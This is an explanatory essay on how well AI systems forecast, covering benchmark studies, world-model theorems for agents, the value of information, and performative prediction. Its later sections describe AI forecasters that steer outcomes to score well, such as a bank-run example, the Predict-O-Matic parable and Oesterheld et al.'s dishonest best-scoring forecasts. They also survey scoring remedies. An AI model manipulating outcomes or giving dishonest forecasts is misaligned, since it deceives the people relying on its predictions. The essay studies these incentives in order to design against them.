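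Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. When asked directly, models correctly identified the hyperinflation crises in 46 of 48 tests. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, noted in one forecast that a currency reform might stabilise Brazil's prices, but it still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. Telling the models the country and starting date reversed the result for Covid-19, from −0.49 to +0.39. But a model given those details may simply remember what happened, a problem that also spoils other tests on past events.

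The size of the effect depends partly on the score. The score measures errors in cases or prices, so it penalizes a forecast ten times too high far more than one ten times too low, and a few very large errors can dominate a model's average. A score based on ratios might rank the models differently. Merrill and colleagues also chose the housing, hyperinflation and Covid-19 examples because they already knew the trend had broken. The measles result is better evidence in this respect because it covers every usable season from 1928 to 1962, mild or severe.

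In most of the experiments, the models did little reasoning before they answered. But in the strategy game, the negative relationship was stronger among the models that did reason (−0.56, compared with −0.42 for all models), so it isn't clear that more reasoning would help. Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that both greater size and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the errors worse.

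All of this is reasoning error. A perfect reasoner with the same 60 numbers would allow for the growth stopping, because rapid growth usually does. So the result doesn't limit what a superhuman intelligence could forecast. But it shows that a system's forecasts of some dangerous events can get worse as the system becomes more capable in general, and that a tournament of yes-or-no questions may not reveal this.

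### Forecasting scientific discoveries

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' ability to reason about science carries over to predicting what scientists will find. They used questions about 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions asked which of four methods would solve a problem, and others asked whether a particular result would appear by a given date. The table shows how often six models were right about results published after their training data ended.

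| Model | End of training data | Choosing the method (chance: 25%) | Whether the result would appear (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 70% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 47% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43% | 45% |

Several of these models were old by the time the study appeared, and stronger ones have come out since, but the table still covers a wide range of ability. The models vary a great deal in how well they choose methods, yet all of them are close to guessing when they predict whether a result will appear. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. When the models had to propose a method themselves, even GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposals matched what the scientists had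 done.

The yes-or-no questions are a strange test of forecasting, however, because a forecaster has to tell real findings from altered ones, which is a different task from judging how likely a discovery is. Wu and colleagues wrote some of the questions from published papers and made others by altering the findings of such papers. One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that certain drugs strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening particular side effects. GPT-5.4's answer was no, on the grounds that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sensible for almost any narrow finding, but it failed here because the question came from a published paper.

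The models also did about as badly on results they could have read about in training. For the four models tested on results from before their training cutoff, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions differed by no more than five percentage points between those results and later ones. This suggests that the low scores aren't due only to the difficulty of predicting the future. Giving the models a search tool limited to earlier publications improved their forecasts, but large errors remained.

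Wu and colleagues also found that the models expected discoveries too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and nearly three years for GPT-4o. Some of this error must come from how they collected the results. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025 and the collection ended in March 2026, so the model could guess a date many years too late but only a few months too early. Discoveries that took longer than expected could not enter the collection. The study therefore gives good evidence that choosing a plausible method and predicting the actual one are different skills, but weaker evidence that AI systems are too pessimistic about scientific progress.

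### Questions that tournaments rarely ask

People who use forecasts often want to know what will happen if they do something. These conditional questions are harder to test, because the condition may never happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are probably better, but the Institute's experts thought they were still behind the best superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether they were better or worse than an average intelligent person.

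Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If the Democrats win an election, the economy may be more likely to do badly the next year because a bad economy helped them win. A politician who took this as evidence that Democrats harm the economy would be mistaken.

One possible solution is to ask for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances and see what difference the election makes when everything else stays the same. Ten circumstances with two possible outcomes each produce 1,024 combinations, which no human team would want to work through but an AI could for a little extra money. At least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The answers are difficult to check because we can't rerun history with one thing changed. The Institute's researchers are using a strategy game instead, since they can reload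 a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows.

AI systems' long-range forecasts are untested because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasting years ahead. He may be right, but we can't tell from the short-range results. AI systems' advantage in constantly checking the latest news should matter less for a question about 2040, and an error in extending a trend has much more time to grow. AI progress may need to be considered separately, since both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

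## Whether a capable agent can do without predictions

AI forecasters answer tournament questions because people set them up to do it. A superhuman intelligence pursuing its own aims might not answer them. It could keep its forecasts to itself, which is a separate matter because announcing a forecast can change the outcome. It could also choose not to work out explicit probabilities, even for its own use. This is often sensible, and greater capability can make it more so. But it is practically impossible for a capable agent to do without any expectations about what its actions will lead to.

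### Choosing actions by their results

An agent that chooses actions by their results needs some estimate of those results. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose the repair takes ten steps, and the robot has a 60% chance of finding an engineer. If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding, the whole repair succeeds about 35% of the time, so the robot should look for the engineer. If each step has a 97% chance, the repair succeeds about 74% of the time, so the robot should attempt it. A robot that reliably chooses well in such cases must somehow respond to those chances, even if it never puts a number on them.

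An agent could avoid the need to predict results by not basing its choices on them. Someone who tells the truth whatever the consequences doesn't have to predict those consequences. But following most rules still requires some prediction. A person who has promised to be home by six, for example, has to estimate how long the journey will take.

None of this shows that the agent's expectations are accurate. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising expected value according to some set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to fit such probabilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about the world.

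*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces another attempt back to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller responds to each situation in a fixed way. A controller that did the same thing in every situation would also meet that condition.

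### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about world models in agents that can reach many different goals. A world model, in their sense, is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which these probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in and never chooses at random.

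The agent's goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, and a goal can include alternatives, as the robot's does. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, so *δ* is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching what it does first. For example, the agent might have to pull a lever ten times, where each pull opens a door with probability *p*. Before pulling, it presses either a red button, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, or a blue button, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 10, a good agent presses red, because the door can't open more than ten times. For low values of *r* it presses blue, unless the door hardly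 ever opens.

An observer can estimate *p* from the value of *r* at which the agent switches from blue to red. If a perfect agent first presses red when *r* is 3, then *p* must be between about 26% and 36%. With 100 pulls and a switch at 30, the range narrows to between 29.6% and 30.6%. The observer doesn't need to ask the agent for a probability, which it may have no way of stating.

An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the observer's estimate less exact. If the estimate is *q*, the theorem guarantees that

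|*q* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a probability of 30% and a failure rate of 10%, the error in the agent's implicit prediction is at most about 7 percentage points if the agent can handle goals with 100 subgoals, and about 2 points if it can handle 1,000. With 1,000 subgoals, the error is at most about 6 points even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one. An agent that can pursue long sequences of goals must therefore have quite accurate implicit predictions, even if it often fails.

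The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with a 0.1% chance of happening, the same formula with 1,000 subgoals and a 10% failure rate allows an error of 0.15 percentage points, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. If the event is a flood, that mistake could lead to heavy losses.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they trained in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered fairly accurate world models on average, and the models became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

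### Short-sighted and specialised agents

The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose goals depend only on its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices can't be used to put limits on any particular probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, which is still an expectation but far less than a world model. Someone choosing between two exits, for example, only needs to know which is more likely to be unlocked, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%.

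An agent with a narrow task may need even less. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees can keep a house warm without any model of the house or the weather, although its designer expected heating to warm the house.

Most useful agents are less specialised than a thermostat but lack the all-round competence the theorem requires. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of imperfect agents, no limit on the failure rate can hold for goals of every length. For example, if an agent performs one step 99% as well as possible, and a goal requires that step 500 times, its chance of success is less than 1% of the best possible.

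Lu and colleagues conclude that a real agent's world model will be accurate in some places and poor in others. Buying something online may depend on a few crucial steps, such as logging in and submitting the checkout form. An agent that understands those steps can succeed even if it is completely wrong about parts of the website it never uses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the same point about design, that a model only has to capture what matters for its purpose.

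A superhuman intelligence is by definition good at nearly everything, so it would need accurate expectations about a very wide range of subjects. This conclusion extrapolates from the theorem, because real agents see only part of the world and the world's regularities can change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see everything, provided they fail less than half the time.

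This extension helps less than it seems to. Cifuentes defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can reach one without knowing that it has. He acknowledges that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world. He also says the result might fail if the agent had to act quickly, as most real tasks require.

### Can an agent rely on habits?

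In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot can look at what is in front of it, react, and look again, without keeping any internal picture of its surroundings. Many successful AI systems have since used a similar approach called model-free learning. They learn to repeat actions that earned rewards, but they aren't trained to predict what those actions will lead to. People also act this way for much of the day. A commuter who catches the 8:10 train every morning doesn't estimate the chance that it will get her to work on time.

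But her habit works because the train usually got her there, and it will stop working if the timetable changes. It also doesn't help her reach the airport. An agent could instead learn enough habits to reach almost any destination, but then an observer could reconstruct a map from its choices, as with the lever. The theorem applies however the agent learned. Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence that model-free systems form implicit world models and that some may even plan.

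The theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Brooks could therefore be right that a capable agent needs no explicit representation of the world. But such an agent must still learn how the world responds to its actions, which is the hard part of building a model.

### Is free information always worth having?

An agent with plenty of implicit predictions still has to decide when to work out an explicit one. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 is a natural place to start. He proved that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before it chooses. (Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for the agent.)

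Suppose the agent will choose some action *a*, and can first find out which of several possible facts *e* is true. Write *U*(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of the action once it knows the fact. It can then pick the best action for whatever it has learned, so its expected utility is the left-hand side of

E[max *U*(*a* | *e*)] ≥ max E[*U*(*a* | *e*)].

The right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing now, when the agent has to pick one action whatever the fact turns out to be. The left-hand side can't be lower, because an agent that has learned the fact can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The two sides are equal if some action is best whatever the agent learns. True information can still lead the agent to a worse choice on a particular occasion, but not on average.

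Ramsey proved this before Good did, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published decades after his death. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher.

The theorem assumes that the information takes no money, time or other resources to get, and that the agent maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extends the result to agents that are unsure what they have observed. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for agents with imprecise probabilities, such as someone who will say only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%.

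Learning the fact also must not change how well the actions turn out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general claim "clearly false" without assumptions like these. A quiz contestant who peeks at the answers gains true information without giving anything up, but she will do worse if the organisers disqualify her for peeking.

The theorem is also hard to apply to forecasts because Good was writing about new evidence, whereas working out a forecast often means thinking harder about evidence the agent already has. An ideal agent has already drawn every conclusion from its evidence, so it gains nothing by thinking. A superhuman intelligence would still have limited computing power, so it could learn something from a long calculation. But the calculation would always take some time and computing power, and the result could come too late to use, as it would for a goalkeeper who took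 two seconds to work out where a penalty was going.

An explicit forecast is worth making only if it might change what the agent does and the expected improvement outweighs the time and computation the forecast takes.

### When protection is cheaper than prediction

Suppose an agent faces a 15% chance of losing 100, and can prevent the loss completely by paying 20 for protection. Without a forecast it should take the risk, because the expected loss is only 15. Now suppose that it can get a well-calibrated forecast that will put the chance at either 50% or 5%. The forecast must come out at 50% two times in nine, since that is the only way for the average to be 15%. The agent will then pay for protection when the forecast is 50% and take the risk when it is 5%. Its expected cost is

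2/9 × 20 + 7/9 × 5 ≈ 8.3.

The forecast therefore saves the agent about 6.7, so it is worth buying at any price below that. But if protection costs only 2, the agent should buy protection even when the chance of loss is 5%. The agent then pays 2 whatever the forecast is, so the forecast is worth nothing. The table shows how the value of the same forecast depends on the cost of protection.

| Cost of protection | Expected cost without the forecast | Expected cost with it | Value of the forecast |
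|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 15 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 15 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 15 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The forecast is most valuable when protection costs 15, because the agent would otherwise have no reason to prefer either choice. When protection is very cheap or very expensive, the right choice is obvious without a forecast.

A better forecast would be worth something even to the agent that can protect itself for 2. If the agent knew for certain whether the loss was coming, it would pay for protection only 15% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.3. That would save only 1.7, compared with 12 when protection costs 20. Even a perfect forecast can't save an agent more than protection would cost.

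Greater capability therefore affects forecasting in two opposite ways. It makes forecasts easier to produce and more accurate, so an agent can make them for smaller decisions. But a capable agent may also be able to prevent or repair a loss so easily that it doesn't need to know whether the loss is coming. For example, a farmer who could grow a new crop in a day would have little use for a hailstorm forecast.

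In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) model how firms adopt AI. In their model, better predictions let a firm replace fixed rules, and the precautions that go with them, with decisions that suit the situation. But a firm that already has good precautions gains less from predictions and may not adopt AI at all. Predictions become more valuable again when changing the old procedures becomes cheaper.

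The resources needed for protection may not fall faster than those needed for forecasting. A more capable agent might also take on larger projects and so have more to lose.

### Long-range forecasts and flexible plans

Millner and Heyen (2021) argue in *Prediction* that uncertainty about the distant future doesn't by itself make long-range forecasts valuable if decision-makers can change their plans along the way. A government that can adjust payroll taxes every year doesn't need to know today how many pensioners there will be in 50 years, because it can use shorter-range forecasts as the date approaches.

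In their model, something like a tax rate has an ideal setting in each period, and the decision-maker's loss grows as her actual setting gets further from it. Changing the setting also adds to her loss, and one large change adds more than several small ones that total the same amount. In every period she receives new forecasts of the ideal setting for each future period. If changes add nothing to her loss, she can wait for the short-range forecast and has no use for the others, but if they add a lot, an early warning lets her start moving gradually.

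Her best choice is a weighted average of the present setting and the settings she expects to be ideal in each period. The weights in the table follow from the formula in the 2018 version of the paper, if she values each period 5% less than the one before. A cost of 1 means that a change of a given size is as bad as being that far from the ideal for one period.

| Cost of changes | Present setting | This period's ideal | Next period's | Two periods ahead | All later periods |
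|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 11% | 6% | 7% |

Millner and Heyen regard 3 as a fairly high cost, yet even at that cost, all the periods more than two away together get only 7% of the weight. The weights somewhat understate the value of long-range forecasts, because a forecast for ten years ahead will still be informative nine years from now. There is also more uncertainty to reduce about the distant future, so long-range forecasts can be worth more than short-range ones if we ignore later updates. When Millner and Heyen include those updates, short-range accuracy is often more important, even when changes are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

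For simplicity, the model treats the ideal settings in different periods as independent, though in practice learning about next year usually tells you something about the year after. It also assumes the decision-maker can pay to undo any change. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, contrasts her with a farmer, who can't switch crops two months after planting if the weather turns bad. He therefore needs a forecast for the whole season when he plants.

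A more capable agent could probably change its plans faster and with less effort than people can. If it can rebuild a factory in a week, it doesn't need the five-year sales forecast that a company wants before building one. So a superhuman intelligence might be much better than people at long-range forecasting and still have less use for it.

### Is intelligence steering or predicting?

Some people who write about AI argue that intelligence is mainly a matter of steering events, so limits on prediction don't matter much. Engineers often control things they couldn't predict for long. The plasma in a fusion reactor would escape almost at once if left alone, but fast, fairly simple controllers use magnets to keep it in place. A robot hand built in Japan wins at rock-paper-scissors every time without any theory of what people tend to choose, because its camera is fast enough for it to respond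 while the other player's hand is still moving.

Pinball shows why frequent correction is effective. A player who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre soon loses track of it if she has to leave it alone. If she can measure again and nudge the ball after every bounce, the error is only about half a millimetre each time, and she can continue indefinitely. An agent free to ignore the rules could also move the ball with a magnet.

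This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos makes a superhuman intelligence harmless, but steering still requires short-range predictions. The player has to know which way a nudge will send the ball, and the robot hand has to predict which shape the fingers are about to make. Benthall similarly treats hacking and social manipulation as partly prediction problems. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is also about steering. They start with an agent that can bring about many different outcomes and show that its choices contain predictions.

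How far ahead an agent has to predict depends largely on how soon its corrections take effect. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth can't steer a rover away from a rock that has just come into its camera's view. Either the rover has to steer itself, or the driver has to plan the route in advance.

Steering can also rely on long-range forecasts that are easy to overlook. A government can limit hurricane damage by ceasing to subsidise houses on the coast years in advance, without knowing when the next hurricane will arrive. But it would have no reason to do so unless it expected hurricanes to keep coming, which is a forecast of a base rate.

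Precise long-range forecasts matter most for irreversible choices. Suppose a dam will bring a gain of 100 if the region stays wet and a loss of 80 if it dries out, and each is equally likely. An agent that builds now has an expected gain of 10. If it knew which would happen, it would build only in the wet case, for an expected gain of 50. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 40 if the agent has to decide today. If it can wait until the climate becomes clear, and waiting loses it 5 in either case, its expected gain is 45 without any forecast, so a perfect forecast is worth only 5.

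A clever agent would often find ways to wait, or build something smaller that it could later remove. That isn't always possible, because doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a species is about to die out. Greater capability might also create more irreversible choices, such as whether to release an engineered organism that nobody could recall. The agent would then badly want a long-range forecast, but it couldn't remove the irreducible error and might have to act on a probability close to 50%, as people do.

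## Forecasts that change the outcome, and forecasts about oneself

An agent that keeps a forecast to itself only has to consider how it will act on the forecast. If it publishes the forecast, other people may act on it too and change how likely the event is. When drivers hear that a road will be quiet, they switch to it and fill it up. A website that predicts you will like a video shows it to you prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. Both examples come from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on forecasts that influence what they predict.

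In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because forecasts influence the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe the difficulty as an infinite regress. If a forecaster changes her forecast to allow for people's reaction, they react differently to the new one, and she has to change it again.

### Can a forecast come true once people have heard it?

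When a forecaster announces that an event has probability *x*, people may react in ways that change its probability to a new value, *g*(*x*). The announcement is self-consistent if *g*(*x*) = *x*, meaning it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *x* that a beach car park will be full, and the announcement changes the actual probability to *g*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*. If she announces 80%, many people stay away and the chance drops to 32%. If she then announces 32%, it rises to 61%. Further corrections take her to 44% and then 54%. The corrections never end, but they get smaller and her forecasts approach 50%. If she announces 50%, the chance is 50%, so the forecast needs no correction.

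Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved for prices that a self-consistent announcement exists whenever *g* is continuous, meaning that it never jumps. Herbert Simon proved much the same that year for elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the front-runner or to the underdog. For a single probability, the proof uses the difference *g*(*x*) − *x*. Because probabilities lie from 0 to 1, this difference can't be negative at *x* = 0 or positive at *x* = 1. It is also continuous, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range, where *g*(*x*) = *x*.

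The theorem doesn't show the forecaster how to find that point. If *g*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, for example, a forecaster who starts at 80% and keeps correcting herself alternates between 20% and 80% for ever, although 50% is self-consistent. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the subject into machine learning, where developers often retrain a model on data that its own earlier predictions have influenced. They proved that repeated retraining converges if the influence is weak enough. For a single probability scored by the Brier score, "weak enough" means that a change in the announced probability always changes the actual chance by a smaller amount.

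If people's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once announced. Suppose the authorities take precautions against an outbreak only if the forecast is at least 50%. The chance of an outbreak is 80% without precautions and 20% with them. Announcing 49% would be 31 percentage points too low, and announcing 50% would be 30 points too high, so 50% is the least inaccurate choice.

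More intelligence would not help here, because no probability the forecaster announces publicly would be correct. She can still know exactly what will follow from each announcement. Once she has announced 50%, for example, she can privately give the outbreak a probability of 20%.

How often this happens depends on how people react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold, so the reaction jumps at that threshold. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics consider continuous reactions so unrealistic that the 1954 theorem rarely applies. That seems too strong for large groups. If a million people each have their own threshold, their combined reaction will be nearly smooth even though each individual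 reaction jumps. However, *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo shows that forecasters can, in a sense, get round the jumps by choosing between announcements at random. In the outbreak example, the forecaster could toss a coin each time and announce either 49.9% or 50%. Half of her announcements would lead to an 80% chance and half to a 20% chance, so over many outbreaks her forecasts of about 50% would come true about half the time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who can practise on enough cases can always find calibrated forecasts of this kind, however people react.

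These forecasts can still be nearly useless. Anyone who separated the 49.9% forecasts from the 50% ones would see that both were badly wrong. In Perdomo's own example, the chance is always one percentage point above the announcement if the announcement is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. Choosing between 50% and a slightly higher number by coin toss gives almost perfect calibration but a Brier score of about 0.25, which is about the worst possible in this example. Announcing 0% every time would give a much better score of 0.01, because it would lower the chance to 1% and make the event easier to predict.

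### Why an accurate forecaster might cause a bank run

When a forecast has no influence, the expected Brier score contains a term *p*(1 − *p*) that the forecaster can't change by saying something else. When it does have influence, her expected score is

*g*(*x*)(1 − *g*(*x*)) + (*x* − *g*(*x*))²,

and both terms depend on what she announces. She can improve the score by matching the probability more closely or by pushing the probability towards 0 or 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two methods learning and steering.

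Suppose a well-known forecaster announces the probability of a run on a bank. If she announces 50% or more, depositors panic and the chance of a run is 99%. Otherwise it is 5%. The table shows what she can expect from four announcements.

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.1100 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.1620 |
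| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Forecasts of a 5% and a 99% chance of a run are both self-consistent, but 99% scores better because a nearly certain run is easier to forecast than a fairly safe bank. A forecaster who wanted only accuracy would therefore announce 99% and ruin the bank, without lying or wishing the depositors harm.

If she did the same to a hundred such banks, about 99 would fail, and her record would make her look like an excellent forecaster. King and Mertens (2023) observe that a history of accuracy seems to count in a predictor's favor, which makes it hard to see what is wrong with self-fulfilling predictions. To find out what she had done, somebody would have to ask what would have happened if she had announced 5%.

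The example assumes that the forecaster takes the effect of her announcement into account. An AI system trained only to fit past data might not do so. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Abram Demski's story about an imaginary prediction machine, explores how such a system might still come to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Commenters on the story suggested that this could happen without any plan. A system might learn that a certain machine's predictions always seem to come true, without recognising that the machine is itself. It would then predict whatever it expected the machine to predict, and so make it come true. This thought experiment shows only that a system could make self-fulfilling prophecies without any wish to influence people.

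### Can a scoring rule restore honesty?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether another scoring method would solve the problem. They had in mind "oracle" AI systems, which would answer questions about the future without pursuing goals in the world. They call a forecast honest, or equivalently self-consistent, if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

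They found that forecasters may have a reason to be dishonest even when only one announcement is self-consistent. For example, suppose that announcing a probability of *x* gives the event a chance of *g*(*x*) = 0.56 + 0.2*x*. The only self-consistent announcement is 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.210. If the forecaster instead announces 76.7%, the chance becomes 71.3% and her expected score improves to 0.207. Exaggerating helps her because it moves the event's chance further from 50%, where events are hardest to forecast.

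Switching to another strictly proper score doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such score, the outcome can react to the forecast in a way that makes a dishonest forecast score best, even though an honest one exists. They also show that for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most ten percentage points if the event's probability moves by at most a fifth of a point for each point the forecast moves. In their simple simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

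For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like with specially designed scores, provided they know a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event. But the stakes in these scores vary enormously with the probability being forecast. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 67% and a few cents when it is near 50%. An AI system trained this way might forecast badly where the stakes are low. They prove that every score that keeps the error small has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

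With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is weak, the possible error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. These results are proved for a forecaster who knows how people will react and maximises her expected score. A forecaster who understood people less well would steer them less effectively.

Announcing 99% in the bank example is honest by this definition, so honesty isn't enough. One remedy is to add a penalty *c* to the forecaster's score whenever there is a run. Her expected score is then 0.0475 + 0.05*c* if she announces 5% and 0.0099 + 0.99*c* if she announces 99%, so she prefers 5% if *c* is more than 0.04. The penalty doesn't distort her forecasts of events she can't influence, since nothing she says changes her chance of incurring it. But whoever sets the penalty must know which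 outcomes are bad. The penalty also gives the forecaster a reason to prevent those outcomes, so she may play down a real danger if calming people makes it less likely.

A developer could instead train an AI forecaster to treat the probability as fixed each time it revises its announcement. In the bank example, a system that starts by announcing 30% observes a 5% chance of a run, moves to 5% and stays there. If it starts at 60%, it observes a 99% chance and moves to 99%. This training removes the incentive to steer the outcome, but whether the bank survives depends on the system's first announcement. In the outbreak example, the system alternates indefinitely between 80% and 20% after the first round.

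Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed removing the influence altogether by asking an AI what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and scoring the forecast only when nobody does. The forecast then describes a world in which people have had no warning. The authorities may want to know this about an outbreak, but it isn't a forecast of what will happen after they read it. The method also requires that they sometimes really don't read the forecast, and on one of those occasions a disaster could happen that the forecast would have prevented.

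Using several forecasters can also help. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price in a model of a prediction market ends up close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little influence on the price, because no trader then gains much by steering the outcome. Rubi Hudson has proposed making forecasters compete so that one gains only what another loses. Making an event easier to predict then helps all of them, so none gains an advantage. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome. Auditing would be difficult, however, if the forecaster were much more capable than the auditor.

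### Forecasting what each decision would lead to

In the outbreak example, the forecaster could announce both an 80% chance without precautions and a 20% chance with them. Both forecasts are correct whatever the authorities decide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly projects global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that such conditional forecasts can work only if the forecast affects the event solely through whatever it is conditional on. If the announcement also leads people to stay at home voluntarily, the chance without official precautions is no longer 80%. The forecaster could add people's behaviour to the conditions, but each addition multiplies the number of forecasts she must make. The method is of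 little use for the bank run, where the event is the depositors' reaction to the forecast.

Conditional forecasts can also be dishonest. In a medical version of an example from Boeken and colleagues, patients recover half the time with treatment A and a quarter of the time with treatment B, and a doctor chooses the treatment with the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for A and 25% for B, the doctor chooses B and the expected score improves to about 0.19. Nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false, because no patient receives A.

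Researchers have proposed several ways to stop this:

- The doctor can sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of facing a test. Some patients then receive the worse treatment.
- The hospital can pay the forecaster according to how many patients recover. She then wants the doctor to choose A, but forecasts of 90% and 10% would earn her as much as the correct ones. A small bonus for accuracy fixes this, but the hospital must know roughly how much the treatments differ so that the bonus doesn't outweigh the difference.
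- The hospital can score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so the forecaster gains nothing from making recovery easier to predict. It has to estimate that probability, which takes at least two patients for each treatment that the doctor uses, and in practice many more for a reliable estimate.

If regulators could use the third method for banks, forecasts of 5% and 99% would both have an expected penalty of zero. The forecaster would no longer have a reason to cause a run, but she wouldn't have a reason to prevent one either.

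### Can a predictor foresee what it will learn?

To predict events that it influences, an agent also has to predict its own discoveries and decisions. Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Someone who could state today the theory she will discover next year would already have discovered it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, since it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge.

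The step about the theory is nearly true by definition, and it holds for a superhuman intelligence too. But it covers only the content of a discovery. A mathematician can reasonably give a 60% chance that somebody will prove a conjecture within ten years, without knowing how the proof will go. When applied to a machine, the argument also assumes that the machine has no quicker way to learn a result than to produce it. The conclusion about history is weaker still, because many events don't depend on the details of any discovery.

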